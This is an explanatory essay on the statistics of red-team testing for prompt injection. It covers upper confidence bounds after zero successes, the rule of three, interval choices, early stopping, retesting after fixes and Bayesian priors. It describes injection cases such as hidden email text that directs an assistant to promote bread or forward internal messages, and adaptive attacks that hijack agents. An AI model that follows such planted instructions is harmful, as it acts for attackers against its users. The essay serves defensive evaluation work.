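# Estimating Very Small Attack Success Probabilities from Finite Red-Team Samples

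## Attack success rates and the three probabilities they may describe

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in content an AI system reads, so that the system obeys the attacker instead of its user. Developers measure a system's resistance to such attacks by attacking it hundreds or thousands of times and counting the successes. For the most resistant systems, the count is now small and sometimes zero. Estimating the true probability of a successful attack from such a count is a statistical problem, but it also requires a clear definition, because people use "attack success rate" for several probabilities that can differ greatly.

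Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the morning's email. One message is a bakery's newsletter that ends with a sentence in white text on a white background, asking AI assistants to end their summary by recommending the rye bread. The user cannot see the sentence, but the assistant reads it, and if the summary ends with the recommendation, the injection has worked. This example is harmless, but an attacker can use the same technique to cause harm. In the system card (the published record of a model's testing) for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes an email whose hidden text tells the assistant to forward a month of internal messages to an outside address. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) compares the technique to phishing, with the AI system in place of the human victim.

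The weakness comes from how these assistants take in text. Language-model agents, which act through tools such as a mailbox or a browser, generally receive the developer's trusted instructions and everyone else's data in one combined input, according to *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) divides that input into a system prompt from the developer, a message from the user, and data segments such as documents, web pages and tool results. The model should follow the system prompt and the user's message, but not instructions in the data. An injection is attacker-written text in the data that the model follows anyway.

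### Trials, scenarios and judges

Red-teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's consent, to find out how it fails. Some red teams only want examples of failure. Teams that want to measure how often attacks succeed count trials, where a trial is one attack attempt with a recorded outcome. "Success" always means success for the attacker.

Each trial takes place in a scenario, which consists of a task, an environment and an attacker's goal. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind built 100 unusually explicit scenarios. In one, the user wants to book a tutoring session, the attacker wants the model to log vital signs in a health tracker, and the model has the tools for both. The scenario also fixes the steps the model has already taken for the user and marks where in the last tool result the attacker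 may insert text. Here, an attempt is the single turn the model takes after reading that text.

A judge, which can be a person, a program or another model, decides whether the attack succeeded. We write it as a function J that assigns 1 to an output if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed. Kurakin and colleagues use a program that awards 0.4 points if the model calls the tool the attacker wanted and up to 0.6 more for the right arguments, and it records a success only above 0.99. A model that logs the vital signs with one wrong number therefore counts as having resisted, although a more lenient judge would count that as a hijacking. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish the judge from the criterion the tester cares about, which the judge only approximates. We assume for now that the two agree.

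A trial then resembles the toss of a coin that lands on "success" with an unknown probability p. After n tosses with x successes, the attack success rate is x/n. This rate describes only the tosses already made, and it can easily differ from p. Suppose p is 0.001 and many red teams run 500 trials each. A team sees no successes with probability 0.999^500, or about 0.61, exactly one with probability 0.30, and two or more with probability 0.09. So about three teams in five report a rate of 0%, and most of the others report 0.2%, twice the true value. No team can report 0.1%, because the smallest nonzero rate possible with 500 trials is 0.2%.

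Chouldechova and colleagues call x/n an estimate and p the estimand, the quantity being estimated. Their criticism of published attack success rates is mostly that people compare rates with different estimands. They liken this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under the old one, which is worthless even if both numbers are accurate.

### Three estimands with one name

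In the coin analogy, p could refer to more than one probability. The result of a red-team test depends on chance because the model usually samples its output at random, and also because of how the attacks and scenarios are selected. A determined attacker, however, does not select them at random.

Start with one attack text a and one scenario s, both fixed. Only the model's own randomness remains:

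p(a, s) = P[J(o) = 1], where o is an output that the model samples when it meets attack a in scenario s.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the elicitation probability of an input. This probability is often small but not zero. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave several small models 313 harmful requests without using any attack technique, and sampled 10,000 answers to each request. With greedy decoding, which picks the most likely next word at every step, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When sampled 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests.

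A tester who wants a figure for the whole system can average over many attacks and scenarios. Let D be a probability distribution over pairs of an attack and a scenario. The average is

q(D) = E[p(a, s)], where the pair (a, s) comes from D.

This number depends on D as much as on the model, so it means little until someone states D. D could be a public collection of attacks with equal weights, or the mix of hostile content that a deployed assistant meets in a month. In many tests D is hard to write down. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate was about 3.2% overall and between 0.5% and 8.5% for individual models. D in this case is whatever the participants chose to try, and nobody can draw a fresh sample from it. An average can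 also combine attacks that differ greatly in harm. CAISI measured a mean success rate of 57% over five attacker goals that ranged from sending an innocuous email to stealing files and demanding a ransom for them.

The remaining quantity concerns an attacker who picks the attack. Let B be a budget and let a strategy be any procedure for producing attacks, including one that reads the model's last refusal and rewrites the text accordingly (an adaptive attacker). Then

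r(B, s) = the maximum, over all strategies within budget B, of P[at least one attempt succeeds in scenario s].

The budget B has to limit what the attacker knows and how much computing and preparation the attacker can use, as well as the number of attempts. If it limited only attempts, the maximum would include an attacker who happens to start with the perfect text. Kurakin and colleagues run teams of AI agents that share notes on what has worked until they break the scenario or use up their allowance, and report the share of scenarios broken. Damianakis and Psounis report success as a function of the number of attempts. Both measure only one of the strategies the budget permits, which gives a lower bound on r but no upper bound. The lower bound can be far above the success rate of fixed attacks. On 1,024 browser tasks in *BrowseSafe++* (2026), the original injections worked against GPT-5.5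 in 0.49% of tasks and adapted ones in 65.23%.

### An invented example

The figures in this table are made up. Each cell gives p(a, s) for the same assistant.

| Attack | Summarise the inbox | Book a meeting | Pay an invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain command | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| Forged system notice | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.00001 |
| Text tailored to this assistant | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.002 |

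A tester who repeats the plain command in the inbox scenario is sampling a probability of one in a million.

Now let D be the attacks that the assistant meets in use: 90% plain commands, 9.9% forged notices and 0.1% tailored texts, spread evenly over the scenarios. The row averages are 0.000001, about 0.000103 and 0.104, so

q(D) = 0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.099 × 0.000103 + 0.001 × 0.104 ≈ 0.000115,

or roughly one in 8,700. Nine tenths of that comes from the tailored texts, which make up one attack in a thousand. A different tester, who gives all nine cells equal weight, gets 3.5% from the same assistant, some 300 times as much.

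An attacker who has the tailored text and one attempt at the meeting scenario succeeds with probability 0.3. That is 300,000 times the first figure and about 2,600 times q(D). A red team that drew 1,000 attacks at random from D would see no successes with probability 0.89. It would then correctly report an attack success rate of 0% for the same assistant.

### Small probabilities and large numbers

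A one-in-a-million chance of a successful attack may be safe for a single user on a single day, but it can produce many successes at scale. An exposure is an occasion on which the system processes an attacker's content. If an attack succeeds with probability p on each of N exposures, the expected number of successes is N × p. With p = 10^-6 and a billion exposures, that is 1,000. This holds even if the exposures are not independent, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values.

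Numbers of that order are realistic. Jones and colleagues note that a typical evaluation has hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a plain-language summary of the same work, gives the example of an attack technique that fails thousands of times in testing and looks entirely ineffective, but works after perhaps a million attempts in use. Prompt injection is particularly suited to mass mailing, since an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a victim.

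The right probability to multiply by the number of exposures depends on what the exposures are. A million attacks drawn from D would produce about 115 successes against the invented assistant. If someone finds the tailored text and sends it to a million assistants that are booking meetings, the expected number of successes is 300,000. Only the mix of attacks has changed, and a tester who estimated q(D) before the mailing would have had no reason to expect that change.

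A related calculation gives the chance of at least one success. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. At least one therefore succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

The probability of at least one success in k attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^k, is close to kp while kp is far below 1. As k grows, the probability rises more slowly, reaching about 63% at k = 1/p when p is small. Angell and colleagues give the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful output. The expected number of harmful outputs is one a day, but the chance of at least one on any given day is 63%, and some days have several. If the attempts have different success probabilities, the product of their individual failure probabilities replaces (1 − p)^k.

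An attack that rarely works can have a high reported success rate if it is tried many times. Chouldechova and colleagues found an example in a published comparison of two jailbreaks (attacks in which the user tries to get around a model's safety training), with reported success rates of 0.89 and 0.31. For the first, a request counted as broken if at least one of 392 sampled responses was harmful; for the second, only one response was sampled. An attack that works one time in a hundred succeeds at least once in 392 independent attempts with probability 0.98, so the gap between 0.89 and 0.31 need not reflect any difference in the quality of the attacks.

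The formula also gives wrong results when p is an average over scenarios with different success rates. The system card for Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic, 2026) reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which at least one did. In its computer-use test, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, or 2,800 in all. With the model's extended reasoning on and no extra safeguards, 15 attempts (0.54%) succeeded. With p = 0.0054 and k = 200, the formula predicts at least one success in 66% of scenarios, or about nine of the 14. In fact, all 15 successes occurred in one scenario, where the success rate was 7.5%, and all 2,600 attempts in the other 13 failed.

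Anthropic could report both figures because it had recorded results for each scenario. Reports more often give a single percentage. For an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic gave a browser attacker 100 attempts per environment and published the share of attacks that succeeded, which was 1.4% with its newest safeguards. It reasonably added that even a 1% rate is a meaningful risk, but a reader cannot tell from the percentage in how many environments at least one attack succeeded.

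Suppose a red team has run n trials, a few hundred or a few thousand, and recorded x successes, where x is small or zero. What can we infer from this about p(a, s) for an attack the team repeated, about q(D) for a distribution it may not have sampled from, and about r(B, s) for an attacker more capable than anyone on the team?

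## What a test with no successful attack shows: confidence bounds and the rule of three

If the probability p that an attack succeeds is 0.0001, about nine in ten tests of 1,000 trials will have no successes. If p is 0.01, the probability of no successes is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. An upper confidence bound is the value of p, between these two, above which a test with no successes is no longer plausible.

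The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and all have the same probability of success, p. This holds if a team repeatedly samples the model's output for one attack in one scenario, where p = p(a, s), or draws a new pair of attack and scenario from D for every trial, where p = q(D). If the trials are related, for instance because the attacks are near-copies, the formulas give a bound that is too low.

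### Deriving the bound

The probability that n independent trials all fail, (1 − p)^n, falls as p rises. The tester picks a level below which a clean result counts as implausible, usually 5%, and solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking the nth root of both sides gives 1 − p = 0.05^(1/n), so the 95% upper confidence bound is

U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For any p above U, a clean run of n trials has a probability below 5%.

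The limit can also be approximated by mental arithmetic. Taking natural logarithms instead of roots gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Cook derives the approximation this way in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* and applies it to a proofreader who finds no typos in 20 pages. The upper limit on the share of pages with a typo is then 15%, but the proofreader cannot conclude that the book has none.

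This is the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought it to doctors' attention in 1983 in "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?". *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) also credits a 1981 note by Louis. Doctors needed the rule because they often report a new procedure as free of some complication after a modest number of patients. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) examined published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. The upper limit for that risk ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the series.

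| Trials, no success | Exact 95% bound | Rule of three | Exact bound as odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% | one in 7 |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | one in 34 |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% | one in 334 |
| 10,000 | 0.02995% | 0.03% | one in 3,340 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0002996% | 0.0003% | one in 334,000 |

The approximation is always slightly too high, which is the safe direction, and from about 100 trials on the difference hardly matters.

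A tester with a target bound for p can solve the same equation for n. A bound of 1% requires 299 trials without a success. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the same figure for keeping the probability of "false certification", in which a system whose p is 1% passes the test without a successful attack, below 5%. A bound of one in a million requires about three million trials.

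### The price of confidence and the price of a lower bound

The tester can choose an error level other than 5%. For a general error level α, the bound is approximately −ln(α)/n, which gives 4.6/n at 99% confidence and 6.9/n at 99.9%. Even at 99.9999%, where the method gives a wrong bound in at most one in a million tests, the bound is only 13.8/n.

Raising the confidence level takes relatively few extra trials. A team that has bounded p at 0.3% with 95% confidence from 1,000 clean trials needs about 2,300 to claim the same bound at 99.9% confidence, but 10,000 to claim a bound of 0.03% at 95%. This is because the required number of trials grows only logarithmically as the allowed error rate shrinks, but is inversely proportional to the bound, so a bound ten times smaller takes ten times as many trials. A sponsor who doubts a result can therefore ask for much higher confidence with a moderate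 increase in testing. Demonstrating the very small probabilities that cryptographers aim for would take an impractical number of trials.

### When a few attacks succeed

If x attacks have succeeded, the tester looks for the p at which so few successes would be implausible. The bound is the solution of

P(x or fewer successes in n trials) = 0.05,

where the left side is the sum of C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i) for i from 0 to x. C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n trials succeed. For x = 0, the sum shrinks to (1 − p)^n and the equation is the one already solved. Clopper and Pearson published this method in 1934. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, note that the rule of three comes from the one-sided Clopper-Pearson limit and that none of the other popular frequentist methods leads to it.

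When n is large and p small, the bound again depends almost entirely on a constant divided by n:

| Successes | 95% upper bound | Bound after 1,000 trials | Trials needed for a bound of 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 0.30% | about 1,000 |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 0.47% | about 1,580 |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 0.63% | about 2,100 |
| 3 | 7.75/n | 0.77% | about 2,585 |

One success in 1,000 trials is an observed attack success rate of 0.1%, but the upper confidence bound is nearly five times as high. With three successes, the bound is only 2.6 times the observed rate. The relative uncertainty shrinks as successes accumulate, so it is hard to measure the rate precisely for a system that almost never fails.

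### Why the textbook interval fails at zero

Most introductory courses teach a different interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed rate x/n. It estimates the standard error as the square root of (x/n) × (1 − x/n)/n, using the observed rate in place of the unknown p. With no successes, this estimate is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, as if p were known to be exactly zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn against this interval for small evaluations of language models. In their simulations with 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

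They drew the true values evenly from 0 to 1, and the method does far worse when successes are rare. In the earlier example of teams that run 500 trials each on a system with p = 0.1%, the three in five that see no success would all report an interval of zero width that excludes the true value. The problem remains after one success in 1,000 trials, when the textbook upper limit is 0.296%, lower than the exact bound for a team that saw no successes in the same number of trials.

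*Learning to Inject* has a useful example of better practice. Its authors, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), ran six stock injection templates against Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 144 banking tasks from AgentDojo, a public benchmark. Two of the templates never worked, and beside each 0.00% the paper gives a 95% interval from 0 to 2.60%. (Some other rates in that column, such as 1.16%, are not whole multiples of 1/144, so the number of valid trials may have varied a little. The intervals assume 144.)

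The 2.60% comes from a method that Wilson published in 1927. It also works with 1.96 standard errors, but it computes the standard error from each candidate value of p and keeps the candidates that lie close enough to the observed rate. With zero successes the condition is p ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Squaring both sides and solving for p gives

p ≤ 1.96²/(n + 1.96²) = 3.84/147.84 = 2.60%.

Other methods give other limits for the same 144 failures:

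| Method | Upper limit with no success | For n = 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook normal interval | 0 | 0% |
| Clopper-Pearson, one-sided 95% | 1 − 0.05^(1/n) | 2.06% |
| Clopper-Pearson, two-sided 95% | 1 − 0.025^(1/n) | 2.53% |
| Wilson, two-sided 95% | 3.84/(n + 3.84) | 2.60% |

The limits of 2.06% and 2.53% differ because the first is one-sided and the second is two-sided. A two-sided 95% interval splits its 5% error between a lower limit that may be too high and an upper limit that may be too low, so its upper limit is a 97.5% bound. When x = 0, the lower limit is zero and cannot be too high, so half of the error allowance goes unused. Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson's interval to Clopper-Pearson because the latter is usually wider than necessary, but at zero successes Wilson's is the wider of the two. When a test has no successes and readers only want to know how large p could be,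 the one-sided limit is the natural choice, as long as the tester reports it as one-sided.

These limits apply only to the attacks in the test. Chen and colleagues also trained a small language model to write text that makes an injection more effective, using feedback from each failed attempt. This attack, AutoInject, succeeded 12.59% of the time on the same banking tasks. That is consistent with the 2.06% bound, which was for a fixed template.

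### Reading a "0%" in a table

Many published 0% success rates come from far fewer than 144 trials. In *The Framing Gap*, by Rahman and Kim (2026), an agent holding a secret reads a web page designed to make it send the secret to the attacker. All ten kinds of attack in the basic set had a 0% success rate against GPT-4o, with 20 trials each. The one-sided 95% upper bound for each kind is 13.9%. An attack that works 10% of the time would fail in all 20 trials with probability 0.9^20, or about 12%.

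Together the ten cells contain 200 failures, which gives a bound of 1.5% on the average success rate over the ten kinds of attack. The rate for any one kind could be much higher. If nine kinds never worked and the tenth worked 13.9% of the time, all 200 attempts would still fail with probability 5%. Each cell's own bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one of the ten is too low can reach 40%. To make all ten hold together with 95% confidence, the tester can allow each a 0.5% chance of error, which raises the bound per cell from 13.9% to 23.3%.

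For one of the ten kinds, Rahman and Kim then reworded the page but kept the attacker's goal. Two of the seven new versions made GPT-4o leak the secret in all 20 trials. Rahman and Kim caution that their intervals account only for random variation in sampling trials, not for the choice of wording.

Sometimes the table does not give the number of trials. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) trains models to ignore injected instructions. On a web-navigation benchmark, it reports that attackers fully reached their goal in 2.4% of cases without the defence and 0% with it, but gives no intervals. The percentages in those rows all fit a total of 84 cases, where 2.4% would be two successes. If that is the total, the upper bound for the defended model is 3.5%, higher than the rate observed for the undefended one. Zero successes against two is weak evidence that the defence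 helped, though it may well have, and other benchmarks in the same paper show much larger drops. When Chen, Zhang and Tramèr later attacked the 70-billion-parameter version on hard AgentDojo tasks, five of their six templates failed in all 32 trials, which gives an upper bound of 8.9% for each, while AutoInject succeeded in seven of 32.

Rounding can hide successes too. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) notes that a reported 0% without a denominator or a rounding convention does not establish that the count was zero. Four successes in 1,000 trials appear as 0% in a table rounded to whole percentages, but the bound is about 0.9%, three times the bound for zero successes. The paper also found that some developers count challenges instead of attempts, with up to 30 attempts per challenge. The unit matters because the bound applies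 to whatever the tester counted. If 200 attempts fail in each of 14 scenarios, the bound on the share of scenarios where an attack would succeed within 200 attempts is 19%, from n = 14. A bound computed from n = 2,800 would apply to single attempts and would require all 2,800 to be independent.

### What "95% confident" means

The 95% describes the method's long-run reliability. If many teams test systems and compute U by the same rule, at most 5% of them will, in the long run, get a U below the true p. The 95% is not the probability that p lies below the bound in any one test. This framework treats p as a fixed number, so the word "probably" cannot apply to it, as Cook points out. A Bayesian can use the word because they describe uncertainty about p with a probability distribution, but they must first specify how plausible different values of p were before the test.

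The distinction matters when interpreting a clean result. Imagine 10,000 tests of 1,000 trials each, all on systems with p = 0.5%. About 67 of the tests end without a success, and each gives an upper bound of 0.3%, which is too low. About 3% of the tests end with one success and give a bound of 0.47%, which is also too low. In total, about 4% of the 10,000 bounds are wrong, which is within the 5% that the method allows. If every system had p = 0.01% instead, every bound would be right. How often a clean result misleads therefore depends on how many vulnerable systems are tested, which the confidence level does not take into account.

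People also mistake the bound for an estimate of p. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, describe it as a worst case and argue that decision makers also want to know the likely risk, which is much closer to zero. When no events have been observed, they propose 0.4/n as a best estimate, derived by minimising the largest expected error. After 1,000 clean trials this is 0.04%, against a bound of 0.3%. A different way of scoring errors would give a different estimate, so 0.4/n is less authoritative than the bound, but the distinction between the two still matters when comparing risks. Hanley and Lippman-Hand describe a contrast agent for X-rays that caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new agent that had caused none in 167. The bound for the new agent is 1.8%, twelve times the known rate of the old one. But 167 patients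 given the old agent would also have had no reactions 78% of the time, so the trial provides almost no evidence about which agent is safer. The same problem arises when a developer compares the bound from a new model's clean test with an old model's well-measured low rate.

A 95% upper bound on p does not translate exactly into a 95% bound on the number of successes in the next test. Tuyl and colleagues show that after 1,000 trials with no successes, a prediction of at most three successes in the next 1,000 has less than 95% confidence. If four successes fall at random among 2,000 trials, all four land in the second thousand with probability of about 1/16, or 6.25%, which is more than the 5% allowed at 95% confidence. For five successes the probability is about 1/32, or 3.1%, so a prediction of at most four meets the 95% level. Tuyl and colleagues therefore suggest a "Rule of Four" for counts.

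### Good systems that fail the test

Suppose a company will release an assistant only if a test shows, with 95% confidence, that p is below 0.3%. It runs 1,000 trials and requires that every attack fail. An assistant with p = 0.15%, half the limit, passes with probability 0.9985^1000, which is only about 22%.

The assistant has an even chance of passing when (1 − p)^n = 0.5, which gives p ≈ 0.69/n. The bound is 3.00/n, so the true p must be about 4.3 times below the limit, or 0.07% in this case. To pass nine times out of ten, the assistant would need p = 0.0105%, about 28 times below the limit. A failed test of this kind is therefore poor evidence that a system is worse than required, and a developer who treats it as good evidence will reject good systems.

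A longer test that allows a few successful attacks is more likely to pass systems whose true attack success rate is below the limit. With 2,585 trials and up to three successes allowed, the limit is still 0.3% and a system at the limit still passes only 5% of the time, but an assistant with p = 0.15% passes 46% of the time.

### Stopping when the result looks good

The Clopper-Pearson bound assumes that the number of attacks, n, did not depend on the results. Red teams often violate this assumption without noticing, for example by running a few hundred more attacks because the first results were disappointing.

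Checking the results repeatedly does not invalidate the bound as long as there are no successes. Decision Science News' *Another rule of three, this one in statistics* describes a simulation in which an inspector checks products until the first defect, then computes 3/n, where n is the number of good products before it. Over 10,000 repetitions at each of three defect rates, the interval from 0 to 3/n contained the true rate about 95% of the time. When the inspector stopped halfway to the first defect, the interval contained the true rate more than 99.7% of the time. 3/n can fall below the true rate p only if the first 3/p products are all good, which has a probability of about 5% however often the inspector looks.

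Extending the test after a success raises the chance of wrongly passing an assistant. Suppose the company with the 0.3% limit tests an assistant whose p is exactly 0.3%. The team runs 1,000 trials and passes the assistant if there are no successes. Otherwise it continues to 1,580 trials in total and passes the assistant if there has been only one success, then to 2,100 with two, then to 2,585 with three. Each of these tests has a 5% error rate on its own. But the team gets four chances, so the probability that the assistant passes at some point rises from 5.0% to 7.6%, 9.4% and finally 10.8%. If the team could keep extending the test without limit, the assistant would eventually pass with probability 1.

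The simplest remedy is to fix n in advance, run all n trials and report the bound for the number of successes observed. If the team wants the option to continue, it can divide the 5% error probability among the planned looks, for example as 2.5%, 1.25% and 0.625%. For a limit of 0.3%, the assistant then passes with no successes in about 1,230 trials, at most one in 2,130 or at most two in 3,000. The three error probabilities add up to less than 5%, so a system above the limit has less than a 5% chance overall of passing.

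A team that wants to check its results after every trial can use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals, one for each n, that all contain p with at least 95% probability. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an ordinary interval's guarantee holds only at a number of queries fixed beforehand. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) builds a simple confidence sequence by giving the nth check an error of 6δ/(π²n²), where δ is the total error. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, the errors add up to δ. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a related sequence to stop sampling as soon as a model's rate of violations is clearly above or below a limit.

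This freedom makes the upper limit much looser when p is small. The simple sequence uses Hoeffding's inequality, which has to hold even for p near one half, where results vary most. After 1,000 clean trials, its upper limit is 9.5%, compared with 0.3% for a test of fixed length. Putting the same error schedule into the Clopper-Pearson formula lowers the limit to 1.7%, still almost six times the fixed-length limit. When successes are rare, a small number of planned looks is usually the better choice.

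Early stopping also requires that the completed trials resemble the skipped ones. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) observes that Inspect, a widely used framework for model evaluations, can shuffle the test items but does not by default. If a file lists the easy attacks first, a team that stops after 300 trials without a successful attack has tested only the easy ones.

### Fixing a weakness and testing again

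When a red team finds a successful attack, the developer normally fixes the weakness. The trial count for the fixed system then starts at zero, because all the earlier trials tested the old one. If one attack in 1,000 trials succeeded, dropping it after the fix and reporting no successes in 999 trials would misdescribe the old system, which did fail. It would not be a valid result for the new system either, because the fix may have changed how the model handles other attacks, for better or worse.

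To bound q(D), the team also has to draw new attacks from D for the new trials. If it repeats the attacks the developer used to design the fix, a test with no successful attack shows only that the fix stops those attacks, and the developer could achieve that by blocking their exact wording.

Even then, a long cycle of fixes and tests can produce a clean record by luck. If the fixes do nothing and p stays at 0.3%, each round of 1,000 trials has a 5% chance of being clean. The chance of at least one clean round is then 40% within ten rounds and 64% within twenty. A report that describes only the last round would look the same as a report on a system that passed at the first attempt.

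Dividing the error among rounds solves this as well. The developer can allow 2.5% for the first test, 1.25% for the first retest and half the previous amount for each later retest, so the total never exceeds 5%. Each halving adds ln 2 (about 0.69) to the constant in the bound, which goes from 3.69/n to 4.38/n and then 5.08/n. With a limit of 0.3%, the first test needs about 1,230 clean trials, and each retest needs about 230 more than the test before it.

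## Adding prior knowledge to a test with no failures

Two assistants that each resist 1,000 attacks get the same upper confidence bound of 0.3%, even if one can send email and the other contains no code for sending anything. Someone who knows how they work would not expect them to leak data equally often. Testers can use such knowledge in a Bayesian estimate, but they have to express it as a probability distribution. When no attack has succeeded, that distribution can affect the estimate more than the test results do.

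The tester describes their beliefs about p before the test with a prior density f(p). A run of n trials without a successful attack (a clean run) has probability (1 − p)^n. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the result so that the total probability is 1:

f(p | n clean trials) = (1 − p)^n × f(p) / ∫ (1 − u)^n f(u) du,

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. The result is the posterior, which describes the tester's beliefs after the test. A clean run of 1,000 trials almost rules out p = 1% but says little about p = 0.01% or anything smaller, so how the tester divides belief among the very small values of p still depends mostly on the prior.

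### Two priors meant to express ignorance

The uniform prior treats all values of p from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After n clean trials, the posterior density is (n + 1)(1 − p)^n and its mean is 1/(n + 2). The probability that p exceeds some value u is (1 − u)^(n + 1). Setting this to 0.05 gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/n, almost the same as the frequentist bound. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) calculates that a nuclear reactor's protection system needs 4,602 clean trials for 99% confidence that p is below 0.001, compared with 4,603 in the frequentist calculation.

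The posterior also predicts future trials. Averaging (1 − p)^m over it gives

P(next m trials are clean | n clean trials) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

For m = n this is just over one half. A tester who starts from the uniform prior and sees 1,000 clean trials should therefore expect only about a 50% chance that the next 1,000 will all be clean. Littlewood and Wright consider this kind of prediction more useful than a limit on p, because being 99% sure of a limit leaves a 1% chance that p exceeds it by an unknown amount.

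Statisticians also use the Jeffreys prior to express ignorance. Its density is proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is highest near 0 and 1. After n clean trials, the posterior mean of p is about 0.5/n and the 95% upper limit is about 1.9/n.

| After 1,000 clean trials | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of p | 0.10% | 0.05% |
| 95% upper limit | 0.30% | 0.19% |
| Chance that the next 1,000 are clean | 50% | 71% |

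The uniform and Jeffreys priors give different results because they assign different probabilities to small values of p. The uniform prior gives a 0.1% probability that p is below 0.001, and the Jeffreys prior gives 2%. Winkler and colleagues show that priors concentrated more strongly at both ends can bring the 95% limit arbitrarily close to zero with the same data. They also point out that all these priors give a 50% chance that p is above one half, which hardly anyone would believe of a new medicine or of a modern assistant.

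Breitung and Maes (2015), in *Estimating Event Probabilities using Zero Failure Data*, defend the uniform prior by arguing that its intervals have the right coverage on average and the shortest average length. But these averages weight every p from 0 to 1 equally, so the criterion already assumes a uniform distribution. It therefore gives little reason to use a uniform prior when everybody expects p to be small.

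### Informative priors

A tester with prior knowledge can express it as a beta distribution with parameters a and b. This behaves roughly like a record of a successes in a + b earlier trials, and n clean trials add n to b. Winkler and colleagues apply this to the new X-ray contrast agent that had caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. They imagine a doctor who expects the new agent to have the same 0.15% risk as the old one and is 95% sure that its risk is below 0.75%. A beta distribution with a = 0.042 and b = 27.96 fits both judgments. After the 167 patients, the 95% upper limit is 0.11%, compared with 1.8% from the rule of three.

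Much of this improvement came from the doctor's prior belief, which already set the limit at 0.75% before the first patient. The fitted distribution also implies beliefs that the doctor never expressed, such as a 50% probability that the risk is below about one in 700 million. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) argue that complete priors in general add unjustified assumptions, and that conclusions are most sensitive to these assumptions when a test has few or no failures.

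Winkler and colleagues reply that avoiding prior knowledge is also risky, because a bound that looks cautious can mislead when it is used in a later calculation. One author's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affects one baby in 250,000. If the rule-of-three bound of 3/13,000 is used as the false-positive rate, the probability that she has the disorder is below 2%. With the posterior mean of 1/14,000, it is 5.3%. The bound makes the disorder look less likely because it overstates the false-positive rate. An operator could make the same mistake by using the upper bound on a prompt-injection detector's false-positive rate to decide whether to take its first alarm seriously.

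This example supports using the mean more than it supports using an informative prior, because a uniform prior would have given nearly the same probability, 4.9%.

Quigley and colleagues warn that adding up separate bounds also gives a total that is too pessimistic. Suppose an assistant has 20 tools, and a team runs 1,000 clean trials against each. Each tool's bound is 0.3%, and adding the 20 bounds gives an upper bound of 6% on the chance that an attacker who tries every tool once succeeds at least once. But if the 20 probabilities added up to more than 0.3%, all 20,000 trials would be clean less than 5% of the time, so the correct bound for the total is 0.3%.

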